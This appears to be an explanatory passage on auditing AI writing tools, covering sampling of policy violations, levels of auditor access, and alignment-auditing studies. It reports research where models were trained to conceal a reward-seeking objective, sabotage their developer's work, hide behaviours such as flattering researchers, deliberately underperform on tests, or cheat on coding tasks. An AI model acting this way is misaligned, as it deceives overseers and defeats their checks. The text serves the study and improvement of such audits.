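An auditor can test whether edits follow a policy only if violations can be counted. This is possible for a rule like "never change the certainty of a clinical claim", but not for "write clearly". Suppose two reviewers compare the old and new versions of 300 randomly chosen edits and agree that 12 broke the rule about certainty. The estimated violation rate is 4 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 7 percent. The auditor should also report how often the reviewers disagreed.

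Ojewale and colleagues describe a bank whose chatbot guided a customer to an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators have to establish whether the model stayed within its intended scope and whether staff followed the controls on deploying it. An auditor of an editing tool should also answer these questions separately. The house-style line could cause the tool to break the rule about clinical claims even if every manager concerned had properly approved that line.

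Paired tests can reveal a slant but can't prove there is none. Suppose the auditor repeats the earlier test of 400 sentences under two names, and the model removes the hedge only under the first name in 30 pairs and only under the second in another 30. The estimated difference in removal rates is zero, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 percentage points either way, so the auditor can conclude that swapping these two names changes the rate by less than about 4 points. The result doesn't cover other names, dialects or drug companies.

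Automated audits can produce far more test cases, but the results depend heavily on how the auditor sets them up. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri, a program in which one model invents situations to test another and judging models score the behaviour from 1 to 10. The study looked at reward hacking, here meaning the use of unintended workarounds to finish impossible coding tasks. When the researchers gave the auditing model a real codebase for inspiration, the average score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of models and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. When they gave it transcripts of the tested model on a related benchmark, scores rose for all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that rise. The tested models did not change, so a rate such as "4 percent of edits" means little unless the auditor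 also describes the test.

Averages can also hide serious cases. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic. Researchers had trained three of five models to sabotage the company's work, and a human auditor working with an automated agent correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three sabotaging models. Its notes on individual conversations nearly always recorded the bad behaviour, and the human found it by reading the conversations with the highest scores. This was an easy case because nobody had trained the models to hide the sabotage. An auditor of an editing tool can similarly read the worst edits as well as count them.

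### How much access an auditor needs

The access an auditor has determines which of these tests are possible:

| Access | What it makes possible | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Repeated requests, paired tests | Count how often the tool drops "may", with the house-style line always in place |
| Logs and system prompts | Tests of the log, reruns with one input removed | Remove the house-style line and count again |
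| Weights | Exact replay, token probabilities, interpretability, further training | Read off the probability of "reduces" and look for a hedging feature |
| Training data | Searches for the source of a habit | Look for press releases that could have taught the model to sound confident |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to query the system, because its outputs are concrete evidence about that system. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice is too strong, because a provider can reroute test requests.

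Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can show that none exists. The 300-edit policy sample bounds the failure rate for ordinary edits, and that bound applies to next month only if next month's edits are similar. If the tool strengthens claims about just one company's drug, the sample may contain no examples. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, and use this to guide the search for inputs that trigger one.

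Casper and colleagues also give an example involving slant, in which an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to conservative or liberal users. If she sees only outputs, she can only compare answers, but access to the weights lets her train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do it, the model has little basis for treating the two groups differently, which is stronger evidence against pandering than many similar answers. A successful classifier would prove less, because a model can represent a user's politics without acting on them.

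They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the company's own test results. This includes the system prompt, which is probably more useful than the weights for working out why the model removed "may".

Auditors also need time to use their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks testing several model versions and settings through the provider's interface, with a little non-public information. The next level takes months or longer, and auditors get partial access to the systems' internals, see samples of training and testing logs, and can switch off safeguards to examine them. The highest is continuous verification designed to detect a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. Few deployers would pay for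 continuous verification of a writing tool, and those that don't shouldn't imply that a few weeks of queries gave them the same assurance.

### Experiments with planted secrets

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. In the best-known game, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high training scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing what to look for. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026) by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

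People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents replaying one. The agents could chat with the model, use interpretability tools and search its training data. A single agent found the objective 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning, which is a reason to give auditors deep access. But the developers had used the same game while building the agents, so the agents may succeed less often on other models.

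Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. It succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat alone, and in 58 percent with its best tool, which had a helper model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text. This method doesn't require access to the model's weights, but it does require control over the raw prompt, which someone testing a finished editing tool wouldn't have.

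Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and then received the stronger training. Average success on these was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. If an audit finds no hidden behaviour in such a model, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

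Part of the problem was that the investigator didn't make good use of its evidence. For one model that cheated on programming tests, an interpretability tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might get more out of the weights. A newer method, which retrains part of the target model and so requires its weights, gives some support for this. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that the method worked on all seven AuditBench models tried. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that clearly showed their documented behaviour, so the result is for relatively clean cases.

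In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite, query access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Researchers planted the behaviours in all of these games, but not the habit of dropping hedges. Karvonen and colleagues got no help with ordinary behaviour from activation-reading tools that had all done well in earlier games of this kind. To check an editing tool's stated reason for one edit, an auditor should therefore ask for the system prompt and permission to rerun the request before asking for the weights.

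### Secrecy and security

Providers have serious reasons to refuse access. Leaked weights could give away an expensive product and let anyone misuse the model. While lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is partly right for the relapse sentence, because the source code would be of little use there. But input and output tests are much more informative when the auditor can also see and change the system prompt.

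A provider could let auditors examine a model without giving them a copy of its weights. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface that runs the auditors' analyses on the provider's servers. Designing one is still an open problem, because some results that seem harmless, such as products of weights and activations, could let someone reconstruct the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work inside the provider's building, as international inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already cover financial auditors, who see many trade secrets. Casper and colleagues add that a company's own staff may be a bigger risk than its auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

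An auditor has good reason to keep the test sentences private until the audit is over, because a provider that knows them in advance can adjust the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

### A model audit statement

Ojewale and colleagues want the record of an evaluation to include what the evaluators tested, with which data, and what limitations they knew of. A statement for the running example, with invented figures, could read:

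> The deployer's log and the provider's record agree that the model received "The treatment may reduce relapse in some patients" at 14:02 and returned "The treatment reduces relapse in some patients". Someone using the writer's account accepted the new sentence at 14:05, and the log still matches the hash that the journal received at 14:06. The auditor found no evidence of whether that person noticed the missing "may". The auditor also randomly sampled 300 of the October changes that the word processor labels as AI edits and found a log entry for each. With 95 percent confidence, no more than about 1 percent of the labelled edits lack an entry. This result does not cover text that staff copied from other AI tools. Twelve of the 300 edits changed the certainty of a clinical claim, which the deployer's policy forbids. The tool gave concision as its reason for removing "may". To test this, the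 auditor reran the request at temperature 1 on the version that the provider identified as the original, 100 times with the deployer's instruction to avoid hedging and 100 times without it. The model dropped "may" in 82 runs with the instruction and 31 without it, so concision does not fully explain how often the model makes this edit. The estimated probability that the model would have kept "may" in this case without the instruction is between 62 and 84 percent. The auditor did not examine the model's weights or training data, test the tool for slant, or assess whether the medical evidence supports "reduces".
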